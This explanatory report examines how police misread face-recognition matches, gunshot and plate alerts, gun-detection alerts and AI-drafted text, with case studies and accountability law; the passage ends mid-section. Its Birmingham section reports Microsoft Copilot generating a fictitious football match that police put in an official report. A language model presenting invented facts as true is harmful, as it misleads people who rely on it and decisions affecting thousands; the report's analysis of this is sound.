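| Chance that the witness picks an innocent suspect | 10% | 50% |
| Guilty suspects picked, per 1,000 line-ups | 60 | 60 |
| Innocent suspects picked, per 1,000 line-ups | 90 | 450 |
| Chance that a picked suspect is guilty | 40% | About 12% |

With ordinary suspects, witnesses are six times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, so a pick raises the chance of guilt from 10% to 40%. With lookalikes, they are only 1.2 times as likely, so a pick raises the chance from 10% to about 12%.

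The 50% is an assumption. A witness who knew the culprit well would presumably be harder to fool, and if she picked an innocent lookalike only 30% of the time, the chance of guilt after a pick would be about 18%. But her confidence wouldn't show that she had picked the right man, because a close enough resemblance could make her just as sure about the wrong one.

### The plate check and the warrant

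The day before the line-up, O'Connell had asked for a check of automatic number-plate readers. An analyst ran the check on 12 January and found that no reader in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach, had recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

On its own, this was weak evidence of innocence, because the cameras don't cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in somebody else's car. But it did not depend on his face. If the cameras would have missed a guilty Dillon half the time and were almost certain to find nothing if he was at home, the negative result would halve the odds of guilt. That would lower the 12% in the example to about 6%, which more than cancels the effect of the line-up.

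Police could have tested the match without relying on anyone's judgement of a face. The lawyers believe the culprit had ordered his food online, which could have left a phone number, an email address or payment details. They also believe police never asked for those records, or for footage of the regular customer's earlier visits.

The case record has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell sent a warrant request to the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor. Its narrative repeated the "93% match" and said that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". This wording made one face search sound like two separate identifications.

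According to the complaint, the narrative left out:

- the negative plate check
- Dillon's denial and his scar
- the manager's statement that the culprit was a regular, and the distance to Dillon's home
- the poor quality of the pictures
- the department's own rule that face recognition results are only leads.

The narrative also said that the manager had given a description similar to the girl's, but left out how little of the encounter the manager had seen. It called the line-up "sequential", although she had also seen all six photographs side by side, which lets a witness choose whoever looks most like the culprit.

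The lawyers allege that no supervisor reviewed the application before it went to the prosecutor. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August. Neither the prosecutor nor the judge could have known about a plate check that nobody mentioned, but either could have asked what the 93% measured, how Dillon came to be in the line-up, or where he lived.

When the deputy came to arrest Dillon on 26 August, Dillon's wife said her husband had never even been up there. The deputy answered, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, after his lawyer gave them evidence that he had been at work that day, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

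### The defendants' response

The defendants do not appear to have published a formal answer to the amended complaint, and the ACLU of Florida's case page, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), gives the status only as "Filed". The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told Action News Jax for its report *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* that it could not comment on pending litigation. In earlier public statements quoted in the complaint, the Jacksonville Beach police said that the decision on a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office, and Sheriff T.K. Waters of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search, said that he would probably throw anyone out of his office who brought him a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest.

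While it was still a defendant, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office said that face recognition results are "never 'matches'" and that liability rested solely with any officer who treated one as enough for an arrest, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. It also said that Jacksonville Beach had agreed to send its officers for training before they used the Pinellas system. Dillon's lawyers believe that the department did not train its officers adequately. Even under such an agreement, O'Connell might not have been trained, because he received a result from another agency and did not have to use the system himself.

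### Lost caveats and evidence counted twice

A caveat can be lost in a single message. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, report that Kimberlee Williams, of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the culprit's picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name.

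The investigator told police in one county that face recognition software had identified her, without saying who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. That message gave detectives no reason to ask about scores or image quality, because it didn't mention software. It also made the first county's suspicion look like further evidence against her, although all three cases relied on one search by a person none of the detectives could name.

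Journalists also leave out caveats, even when they are criticising the police. Reason's article about Dillon says the software "concluded with 93 percent confidence" that he was the suspect, which is the misreading the complaint warns against. The complaint in another Jacksonville case, Jalil Richardson's, describes an "85% match". Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports this as identification at "85 percent accuracy".

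*The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects* (2017), by the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues, describes two ways bias can travel through an investigation. In a bias cascade, information irrelevant to a task passes from one stage to the next and influences whoever works there. In a bias snowball, the bias also grows, as pieces of information from different sources influence one another.

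If the complaint is accurate, O'Connell's comparison of the faces looks like a cascade. Before he compared Dillon's mugshot with the footage, he had read that the two were a 93% match, and the experiments with labelled faces suggest that this would have made him accept a weaker resemblance. The cascade became a snowball if the match and the manager's later pick each made him surer of the other. The warrant narrative combined them in this way, but nobody else can know what O'Connell thought.

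The line-up went wrong because the face search had put Dillon's photograph in it, and he looked like the culprit. The search may not have biased the manager, since nothing in the complaint suggests that she knew about it. Keeping such information from the witness and the officer who runs the line-up is a good precaution against bias, but it would not have changed that resemblance.

Treating dependent evidence as independent can make weak evidence look strong. In the invented example, the suspect starts with a 10% chance of being guilty. A witness then picks him, and a detective compares the pictures and agrees. Someone who treats each as an ordinary independent identification, six times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, will put the chance of guilt at 80%. If the suspect is a lookalike and each identification is only 1.2 times as likely when he is guilty, the chance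 is about 14%.

Police followed a similar pattern in other wrongful arrests. In more than half of the known American cases, according to Dillon's lawyers, a witness picked the wrong person from photographs after a false match. In some others, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's own comparison of two pictures. These cases don't show how often witnesses pick the wrong person after a false match, because if a witness picks no one, police may never arrest the suspect.

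### One fault in thousands of cases

The error in Dillon's case passed along a single chain, but a fault in software used in many investigations can introduce the same error into all of them at once.

In August 2019, Denmark's director of public prosecutions barred prosecutors for two months from using mobile phone location data as evidence. The national police had found faults in the software that converts phone companies' raw records into a form investigators can use. The software had dropped some records, which left gaps in the record of phones' movements. Police also found data that linked phones to the wrong masts, which could place an innocent person near a crime. The authorities began reviewing about 10,700 cases going back to 2012, and The Guardian reported in September that Denmark had released 32 people from custody as part of the review.

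The review and the releases do not show that any court convicted the wrong person. Location data are usually only part of a case, and a missing record could have hurt either the defence or the prosecution. But an investigator had little chance of noticing a fault in an affected map, because a map with missing records looks like an ordinary one. Comparing it with maps from other cases wouldn't have helped either, because software that puts a mast in the wrong place does so in every case involving that mast. A second expert working from the converted data would have repeated the mistake, so someone had to go back to the phone companies' raw records to find it.

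### Forecasts that supply their own evidence

An error in one crime forecast can spread to later ones because some of the data for each new forecast comes from how police responded to the last. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of drug dealing, but police have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day, a program sends a patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds a new offence one day in five. After 100 days, the first district has about 31 offences on record and the second still has 10. A commander who looks at those figures will think the program has found the centre of the drug trade.

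Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this idea with data from Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They estimated from a national drug survey and population data that drug users lived across much of the city, but the police had recorded drug crimes mainly in a few poorer, largely non-white areas. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. It would have sent officers back to the same areas and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the program sent them, its forecasts for those areas rose further relative to the rest of the city.

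This was a simulation, and Oakland's police did not follow these forecasts. PredPol has also said that it does not forecast drug crime. The type of crime matters because police mostly discover drug offences by looking for them, whereas car owners usually report thefts regardless of where police patrol.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled the problem mathematically as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. The program draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. If one district has even slightly more crime than the other, its colour gradually takes over the urn, and it eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Including crimes that residents report weakens the effect in the model but doesn't remove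 it. Ensign and colleagues also showed that a program can correct for the effect by giving less weight to crimes found where it was already likely to send a patrol.

The officer's misreading is similar to the one in Dillon's line-up. Finding a drug deal inside a marked box seems to confirm the forecast, even though the officer might have found one just as easily in an unmarked street. To test the forecast, police would also have to look where the program did not send them.

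### How many wrongful arrests are there?

As of June 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT* reported seven in 2024, and Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026. The fifteenth appears to be Richardson's. Dillon's lawyers say Richardson was at work 400 miles away in North Carolina at the time of a car theft. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested him after a face search and a line-up, and he spent nearly three months in jail.

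The total number of wrongful arrests depends on which cases are included. Lynch is not on Yu and Wessler's list, but Dillon's lawyers include his case in their account. Biometric Update also describes a supermarket assistant manager whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested. A man trying to meet a child online had sent an undercover officer photographs taken from the manager's Facebook page. The software correctly matched the face to the manager, but police misread the match as identifying the sender. This was a wrongful arrest after a face search, but a count limited to false matches would leave it out.

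The true number is almost certainly higher. The ACLU of Maryland said of the 14 cases then on the list that there was "no telling how many more" people had suffered the same thing. Cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. According to Yu and Wessler, police in her case concealed their reliance on face recognition from the court that issued the warrant. A defendant who never learns about a face search can't complain that it was wrong, and when prosecutors drop a case for lack of evidence, there may be no public sign that it began with face recognition.

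The growth in the count therefore doesn't show that police are making more mistakes. They may be running more searches, or lawyers and journalists may have become better at finding old cases.

Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate, because there is no national count of arrests that followed face matches. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be a rate of one in 100 if there were 1,500 such arrests, but one in 10,000 if there were 150,000. The number of searches can't be used instead, because many searches lead to no arrest.

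The known cases are also skewed toward people who could prove they were somewhere else. Dillon and Richardson had evidence that they were at work, and Williams had social media posts that placed her in Oklahoma. An innocent man who lived near the restaurant and had spent that evening alone would have found it much harder to clear his name, and his case would be less likely to appear on any list of known cases.

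## Does the same thing happen with alerts and AI-written text?

Police have also misread alerts and AI-written text, for partly different reasons. A detective can take days or months to check a face match, but an officer responding to a gunshot alert or a number-plate hit has minutes and may arrive expecting to face a gun. Readers of AI-written text are under no such pressure, but nothing in the text shows them which sentences might be wrong.

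### What a gunshot alert tells an officer

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, uses microphones spread across a neighbourhood. When a bang reaches several of them, an algorithm checks whether it resembles gunfire and calculates where it came from. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so if one microphone picks up the bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. All the places that fit this difference form a curve on the map. Readings from more microphones add more curves, and the source lies where they cross. The system also uses the angle at which the sound arrives.

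The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes what happens next. The audio goes to a vendor office, where an employee titled "acoustic expert" listens to it and decides whether it is gunfire. This step should remove fireworks, which the company acknowledges can set off the sensors. If the employee decides that it is gunfire, an alert appears in an app that dispatchers, police analysts and some officers can see. In Chicago, dispatchers gave these alerts the same priority as a gun crime in progress, and the department warned officers in its rules that one or more offenders might still be there.

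A gunshot alert means that an algorithm and one listener classified a sound at a particular spot as gunfire. An officer may conclude that somebody fired a gun, that the gunman is still nearby, or that a man walking away from the spot is the gunman. The alert directly supports only the first conclusion.

The Inspector General's office traced what became of every alert that Chicago police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021.

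| | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Police responded | 50,176 | 100% |
| Police recorded an outcome | 41,830 | 83.4% |
| The outcome indicated a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Police documented at least one linked stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Police recovered a gun in a linked stop | 152 | 0.3% |

EFF (2021), a digital rights group, misread these figures when it said 9% of alerts with a recorded outcome led to evidence of a gun crime. The correct share is 10.9%, since the 9.1% figure also counts 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome. The mistake is understandable because the office's own summary puts the 9.1% next to the number of alerts with a recorded outcome.

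The vendor responded that its system is 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). This doesn't contradict the Chicago figures, because a lack of evidence doesn't prove that an alert was false. The shooter may pick up the spent cartridges, a revolver doesn't eject any, and the bullet may land several streets away.

In Chicago's records, police found evidence after 10.9% of alerts. That figure equals the share of alerts that were real gunfire multiplied by the chance that police found evidence after real gunfire. If 97% of the alerts were real, police found evidence after about 11% of real shootings. If police found evidence after half of real shootings, only about 22% of the alerts were real. Both combinations produce 10.9%, so the records don't show how accurate the system is.

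The vendor's figure, by contrast, probably undercounts mistakes. The audit behind it, which the company commissioned from the consultancy Edgeworth Analytics, relied on police customers to report them, and an officer who searches a street and finds nothing usually doesn't know whether there was a mistake to report.

New York's results were similar to Chicago's. In the months that city auditors reviewed, 80% to 92% of alerts were not confirmed as shootings, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. The vendor replied that the audit used the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reports. Whether or not the vendor is right, the contract's performance standard focused on missed shootings and did not measure how many alerts were confirmed, according to the Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s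 Oversight*. A vendor penalized only for missing gunfire has good reason to send alerts for doubtful sounds. Officers then receive more false alerts, much as detectives receive more wrong names when a force lowers the threshold on its face search.

### The people near the sound

Even if the vendor is right that nearly every alert is real gunfire, an officer would be wrong to assume that a person near the spot fired the gun. Chicago police stopped 1,740 people in connection with the 1,056 alerts in the table, including seven people after a single alert. They recovered a gun after about one in seven of those alerts. This figure probably overstates how strongly an alert alone implicates someone nearby, because officers presumably chose whom to stop partly on other grounds, such as how people behaved.

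Chicago officers also drew conclusions from alerts unrelated to the stop they were making. The Inspector General's office searched stop reports for mentions of ShotSpotter and found 1,366 that matched no particular alert. In a sample of 72, many referred to how frequent alerts were in the area. The office concluded that the system had changed how some officers see and treat people in places with frequent alerts.

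Police thus came to treat a record of bangs as a reason to suspect whoever lived nearby. The number of alerts is a poor guide even to where gunfire happens, because only 12 of Chicago's police districts had sensors, and a district without them could have plenty of gunfire but no history of alerts.

Police may still learn from the alerts about shootings that nobody reports. The Inspector General's office cites 2016 research that found only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to an emergency call. However, that research used ShotSpotter data to measure gunfire, so if some of the incidents were fireworks, residents reported shootings more often than the figure suggests.

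### A misread plate and an old list

A number-plate reader photographs a plate, converts the picture into characters and checks them against a list of wanted vehicles. A hit can mislead an officer because the reader has misread the plate or the list is out of date.

Denise Green's case is an example of the first. One night in March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 on her plate as a 7, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). The misread number matched a stolen plate. The officers in the patrol car couldn't read her plate in the dark, so they radioed the camera's version to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it was on file as stolen. That check used the same wrong number, so it repeated the camera's error. It did reveal a mismatch, because the stolen plate belonged to a GMC truck and Green was driving a Lexus.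 A sergeant further along the road stopped her without comparing the plates, and officers handcuffed her at gunpoint.

In Brian Hofer's case, the camera read the plate correctly. Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, was driving a rental car through Contra Costa County, California, in November 2018 when sheriff's deputies stopped him and his brother at gunpoint. According to his lawsuit, the car had been stolen earlier and police had recovered it, but nobody had taken it off the list of stolen cars.

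An officer can catch a misread plate by looking at it, often in seconds and before stopping anyone. But Hofer's plate matched the entry, so looking at it would only have made the deputies more confident. They needed to ask the agency that had listed the car whether it was still missing.

### A cancelled alert at a school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, software that searches pictures from the school system's cameras for guns, flagged him as possibly armed. Police arrived 19 minutes later and drew their guns on him, although three people had reviewed and cancelled the alert.

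Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

- 7:04 p.m.: the software sent an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police reviewed it and cancelled it. Under the school system's procedure, nobody should have taken any further action.
- 7:17: the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who rang the local precinct because it was after school hours.
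- 7:23: the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The principal had no role in reviewing alerts but received notifications "for awareness purposes". The state's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation also came by text, and someone enlarging a picture on a phone could easily miss it. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

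Once the principal had passed the alert on, the safety office could not easily withdraw it. The school system loses control over alert notifications when police become involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn’t discriminate based on color*. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the county police department, yet the precinct still sent officers. The alert also lost its caveats as it was passed on, as happened in Dillon's case. The software had flagged a possible gun for a person to check, but the officers went to find a suspicious person with a weapon.

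An uncancelled alert would not have been strong evidence either. The school system has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The principal may not have known this. The inspector general's office heard that principals had received in-person training, but could not verify it because nobody supplied attendance records.

Still, a principal who thinks a pupil may have a gun has good reason to ring the police, even if the chance is small. The mistake was to treat the alert as unexamined when three people had examined it. The cancellation had been available for 11 minutes, so speed doesn't fully explain the mistake.

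School officials said the software had worked as intended. In one sense it had, because it was meant to show possible guns to a trained reviewer, who rejected this one. But the published explanations of why it flagged Allen differ, so a reviewer would learn different things from them about what tends to fool the software. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed the alert to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that the image police showed him looked like a bag of crisps and nothing like a gun.

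The inspector general found no sign of racial bias in the alert. Allen's grandfather wasn't persuaded, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The answer depends on how a person read the picture, so it can't be found by testing the software.

Body-camera footage shows officers doubting the alert after they found a bag where they expected a gun, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. Allen is now in therapy and avoids the benches where he was sitting.

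### Reports drafted from body-camera audio

Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon launched in 2024, writes first drafts of police reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the police records system.

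The software works only from sound, so if an officer sees a knife on a kitchen table and nobody mentions it, the knife won't be in the draft. The officer therefore has to look for missing facts as well as wrong ones, and missing facts are harder to notice because they aren't on the page. The officer must also check that the transcript has the right words, attributes them to the right people, and separates the incident from other sounds in the room.

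Some mistakes in AI-drafted police reports are obvious, but others are easy to miss. Police in Heber City, Utah, told the television station Fox 13 that a draft described an officer turning into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police forces that they would not accept AI-drafted reports, and gave the example of an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how often such errors survive the officer's review, so these examples don't show how common they are.

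There is better evidence on whether AI saves officers time. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI-assisted report writing in the patrol division of a medium-sized American police department. The trial covered 85 officers and 755 reports, and the software made no significant difference to how long officers took to write them.

That result may be less discouraging than it sounds. Officers who used the time they saved on typing to check the draft properly would show no overall gain, and the trial measured only how long reports took, not how carefully officers read them. A force that reports large savings should therefore find out whether its officers are typing less or checking less.

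A lawyer who finds a false sentence in a finished report will want to know whether the officer or the software wrote it. EFF reported in July 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to keep its original draft. Without the draft, the lawyer can compare the report with the recording but can't check an officer's claim that the software wrote the sentence.

American states have begun to regulate AI-written police reports. A 2025 Utah law requires police to disclose that a report contains AI-generated text and requires the officer to certify its accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, also requires agencies to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, and to record which footage the software used. A judge needs that draft to see which parts of the report the software wrote, because a disclosure only shows that it wrote some of the text.

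Even a kept draft can't show what the officer would have remembered without it. An officer who reads the draft before writing from memory may never form a separate account to compare with the recording. Experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and others have shown since the 1970s that people who read a misleading description of an event they saw often remember the false detail. The ACLU raised this concern about AI-drafted reports in 2024. The experiments did not involve such reports, so the size of the effect on police is unknown. If it is substantial, an officer could honestly testify to something they knew only from the draft.

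### A football match that never took place

In Birmingham, England, false statements from an AI assistant were used in a decision about thousands of people. On 16 October 2025, the local safety advisory group, which advises the city council on large events, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend its match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, concludes that West Midlands Police were the main driver of the decision. The force's argument relied heavily on disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in November 2024.

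The ban caused a political row, and the group met again on 24 October. For that meeting, the force wrote a report stating that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United, in the group stage of the Europa Conference League, on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026) says that an interviewee from the force attributed the statement to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The interviewee called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a language model generates as fluently as a true one. The competition, stage and date made it look as if a person had looked the match up. Apparently nobody checked the statement against a fixture list, although these details made that easy to do.

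The fictitious match can't have caused the ban, because the group had imposed it eight days earlier. But the force had used AI-generated material before then. On 9 October, the group's chair asked for a clearer reason to exclude the fans. A commander replied by letter the next day, making doubtful claims about Amsterdam, including that people "were thrown into the river". The committee attributes some of the letter's claims to an AI search but doesn't specify which. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies at the meeting on 16 October, but said that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

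Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the later report. Four of them show how far it was from the evidence.

| What the force wrote about Amsterdam | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
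| Fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Not everything on the list came from Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later admitted that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris, so somebody may have attached the number to the wrong city. A member of the safety group who read the report could not tell whether a claim was a commander's assumption or false text generated by a language model, because the force presented both as fact.

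Cooke and the committee both concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's judgement. Officers had come to see the Maccabi fans as the main danger and did not properly test claims that supported this view. They could have checked the claim about the river against the official Dutch reports, which the force had already assessed and which showed that the victim was a Maccabi fan. Some of the material had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

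The safety group could also have caught the errors, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The committee criticised the group for not challenging the police, though members of such a group would normally expect the police to have checked their own intelligence.

Even the force lost track of where the West Ham statement came from. Guildford told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence in January. It also saw evidence suggesting that officers had used Copilot without authorisation.

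On 14 January 2026, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said she no longer had confidence in Guildford. No home secretary had said this of a police chief for two decades, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). Guildford then stepped down, according to Hello Rayo's *West Midlands Police respond to Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban report*. The force says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work. By September, the police complaints body was investigating Guildford and three other officers and staff for gross misconduct, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

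### Too little time and too little doubt

More time would have helped the sergeant who stopped Denise Green. West Midlands Police had two weeks between the commander's letter and the written report, and several more before MPs first questioned them, but the time did not help because nothing in the text showed which sentences needed checking. An alert looks like a machine's output, and most police procedures treat it as something to confirm, but a paragraph from Copilot looks like the rest of a police report once someone has pasted it in.

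False alerts also tend to be discovered sooner. The officers at Kenwood learned within minutes that Allen had no gun, and reading Green's plate correctly was enough to clear her. Gunshot alerts are an exception, because officers may find an empty street after either a false alert or a real shooting. The errors about Amsterdam went uncorrected until *The Sunday Times* obtained the force's report and asked the Dutch police about it in November, and a newspaper is unlikely to look into a false sentence in a routine burglary report.

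Language models calculate probabilities as they write, and these could be used to give each sentence a confidence score. But the probabilities measure how likely a word is to come next, not whether the statement is true. "West Ham United" is a likely phrase in a sentence about a match in England. An officer who saw 93% beside it could misread the number in the same way as a face match score.

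## Who is accountable when police act on a misread output?

When police misread an output and arrest the wrong person, several people have usually contributed to the mistake, and each has a reason to blame somebody else. An American court will not award damages for the mistake alone. The arrested person must show that one of these people broke the law, or that the city's policies or training caused the violation. In England and Wales, the head of the force is liable for unlawful arrests by its officers, so it is easier to know whom to sue.

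### Eight people and one arrest

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for her supposed part in a carjacking. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ended her lawsuit with its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which describes how many people had handled the case before her arrest.

The victim had spent part of the day with a woman who seemed to be working with the robber. Officer LaShauntia Oliver found petrol station footage of the woman and asked the department's intelligence unit for a face search, which returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. Another detective put an eight-year-old mugshot of Woodruff in a photo line-up, and the victim picked it. Oliver then wrote a warrant request, a captain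 approved it, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it.

Oliver realised she had the wrong woman as soon as she saw Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant, unlike the woman in the footage. By her own account, she told a superior, who advised her not to press Woodruff too much. She tried to reach the prosecutor's office and couldn't. She also told the magistrate at the first hearing, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff went from the detention centre to hospital with contractions, and the charges stood for another 19 days.

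Each of the eight officials could say that another was responsible, and people in the same positions can do the same in most such cases. The last column of the table refers to claims under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting under state authority.

| Who | Reason for pointing to somebody else | Can the arrested person win damages? |
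|---|---|---|
| Officer who sought the warrant or made the arrest | An analyst supplied the name and a judge approved the warrant | Yes, but the officer has strong defences |
| Analyst who ran the search | The result was only a lead, and others decided what to do with it | Possibly, with similar defences |
| Supervisor | The officer knew the case, and the paperwork looked complete | Only for the supervisor's own conduct |
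| Police force or city | The officer ignored the rules, or another agency ran the search | Only if a policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation |
| Vendor | The contract told users to verify every result | Rarely, because a private company usually isn't acting with state authority |
| Prosecutor | The officer's account left things out | Not for the decision to charge |
| Judge | The application showed probable cause | Not for a judicial decision |

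### Many hands, or a new kind of gap?

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article. He preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed and what they knew or should have known. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole, because either approach can condemn people who could not have changed the outcome and excuse people who could. By his standard, the investigator who chose one face out of 73 remains partly responsible even though Oliver wrote the warrant request.

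The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned from data, its maker and its operator may be unable to do either. It would then be unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

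Police face searches don't fit this argument well. Nobody in Detroit could have predicted that the software would list Porcha Woodruff, but anyone who understood face searches could have predicted that it would list innocent people. This was especially predictable because the woman in the probe image wore a hat that hid her forehead and might not have been in the gallery.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a third possibility. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. The Pinellas sheriff's statement in the Dillon case, that liability rested solely with any officer who treated a match as enough for an arrest, would put the officer in this position. But a detective usually has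 more control than a pilot whose cockpit systems are failing, because the detective can put off an arrest for a day and ask where the suspect works.

Other philosophers reply that there is no new gap in responsibility, because people chose to build the tool, buy it and rely on it. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for a learning machine depends on the arrangements people make for it, not on how complex it is. A company that sells a product whose behaviour it can't predict is responsible for taking that risk, and so is a police force that uses one.

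This reply seems right about the known wrongful arrests. A face search leads to an arrest only if somebody acts on it, and the people involved had warnings or could easily have got them. A harder case would be an error that no developer could have foreseen and no careful officer could have caught. But the reply concerns who deserves blame, and a person who has spent months in jail also needs to know who will pay, which depends on the law.

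### What American law asks

American police need probable cause to arrest someone, which means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. This takes more than mere suspicion but much less than the proof needed for a conviction. The Supreme Court has declined to define probable cause as a percentage, so calculating the odds that a face match is correct can't settle whether the match is enough for an arrest.

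If a judge has signed a warrant that looks valid, the officer normally has a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. To defeat it, the arrested person has to prove that the officer misled the judge deliberately or recklessly, and that the misleading information mattered. To decide whether it mattered, the court deletes the false statements from the application, adds the facts the officer left out, and asks whether the corrected application shows probable cause.

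Officers also have qualified immunity. Even if they violated somebody's rights, they don't have to pay damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time, which usually requires an earlier ruling on similar facts.

These rules protect an officer who sincerely misreads an output. A detective who believes that a 93% match means a 93% chance of guilt, and says so in a warrant application, has not lied. The arrested person has to show recklessness instead, for example by proving that the detective had read a warning not to treat a match as an identification.

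An officer can usually rely on what colleagues report without repeating their investigation. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted that police who are asked to help carry out a warrant may assume that the requesting officer had shown probable cause. If that officer had not, the arrest is still unlawful. The rule makes sense when a court can question the colleague about what they saw and how they knew, but less so when the original source is software, since the analyst who passed on the result may not know why it appeared.

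### Why Woodruff lost and Osorio may go on

When Judge Judith Levy ruled on Woodruff's case in August 2025, the city was no longer a defendant and only Oliver remained. Levy rejected Oliver's argument that she wasn't liable because other officers had carried out the arrest. An officer who leads an investigation and obtains the warrant can be liable for the resulting arrest.

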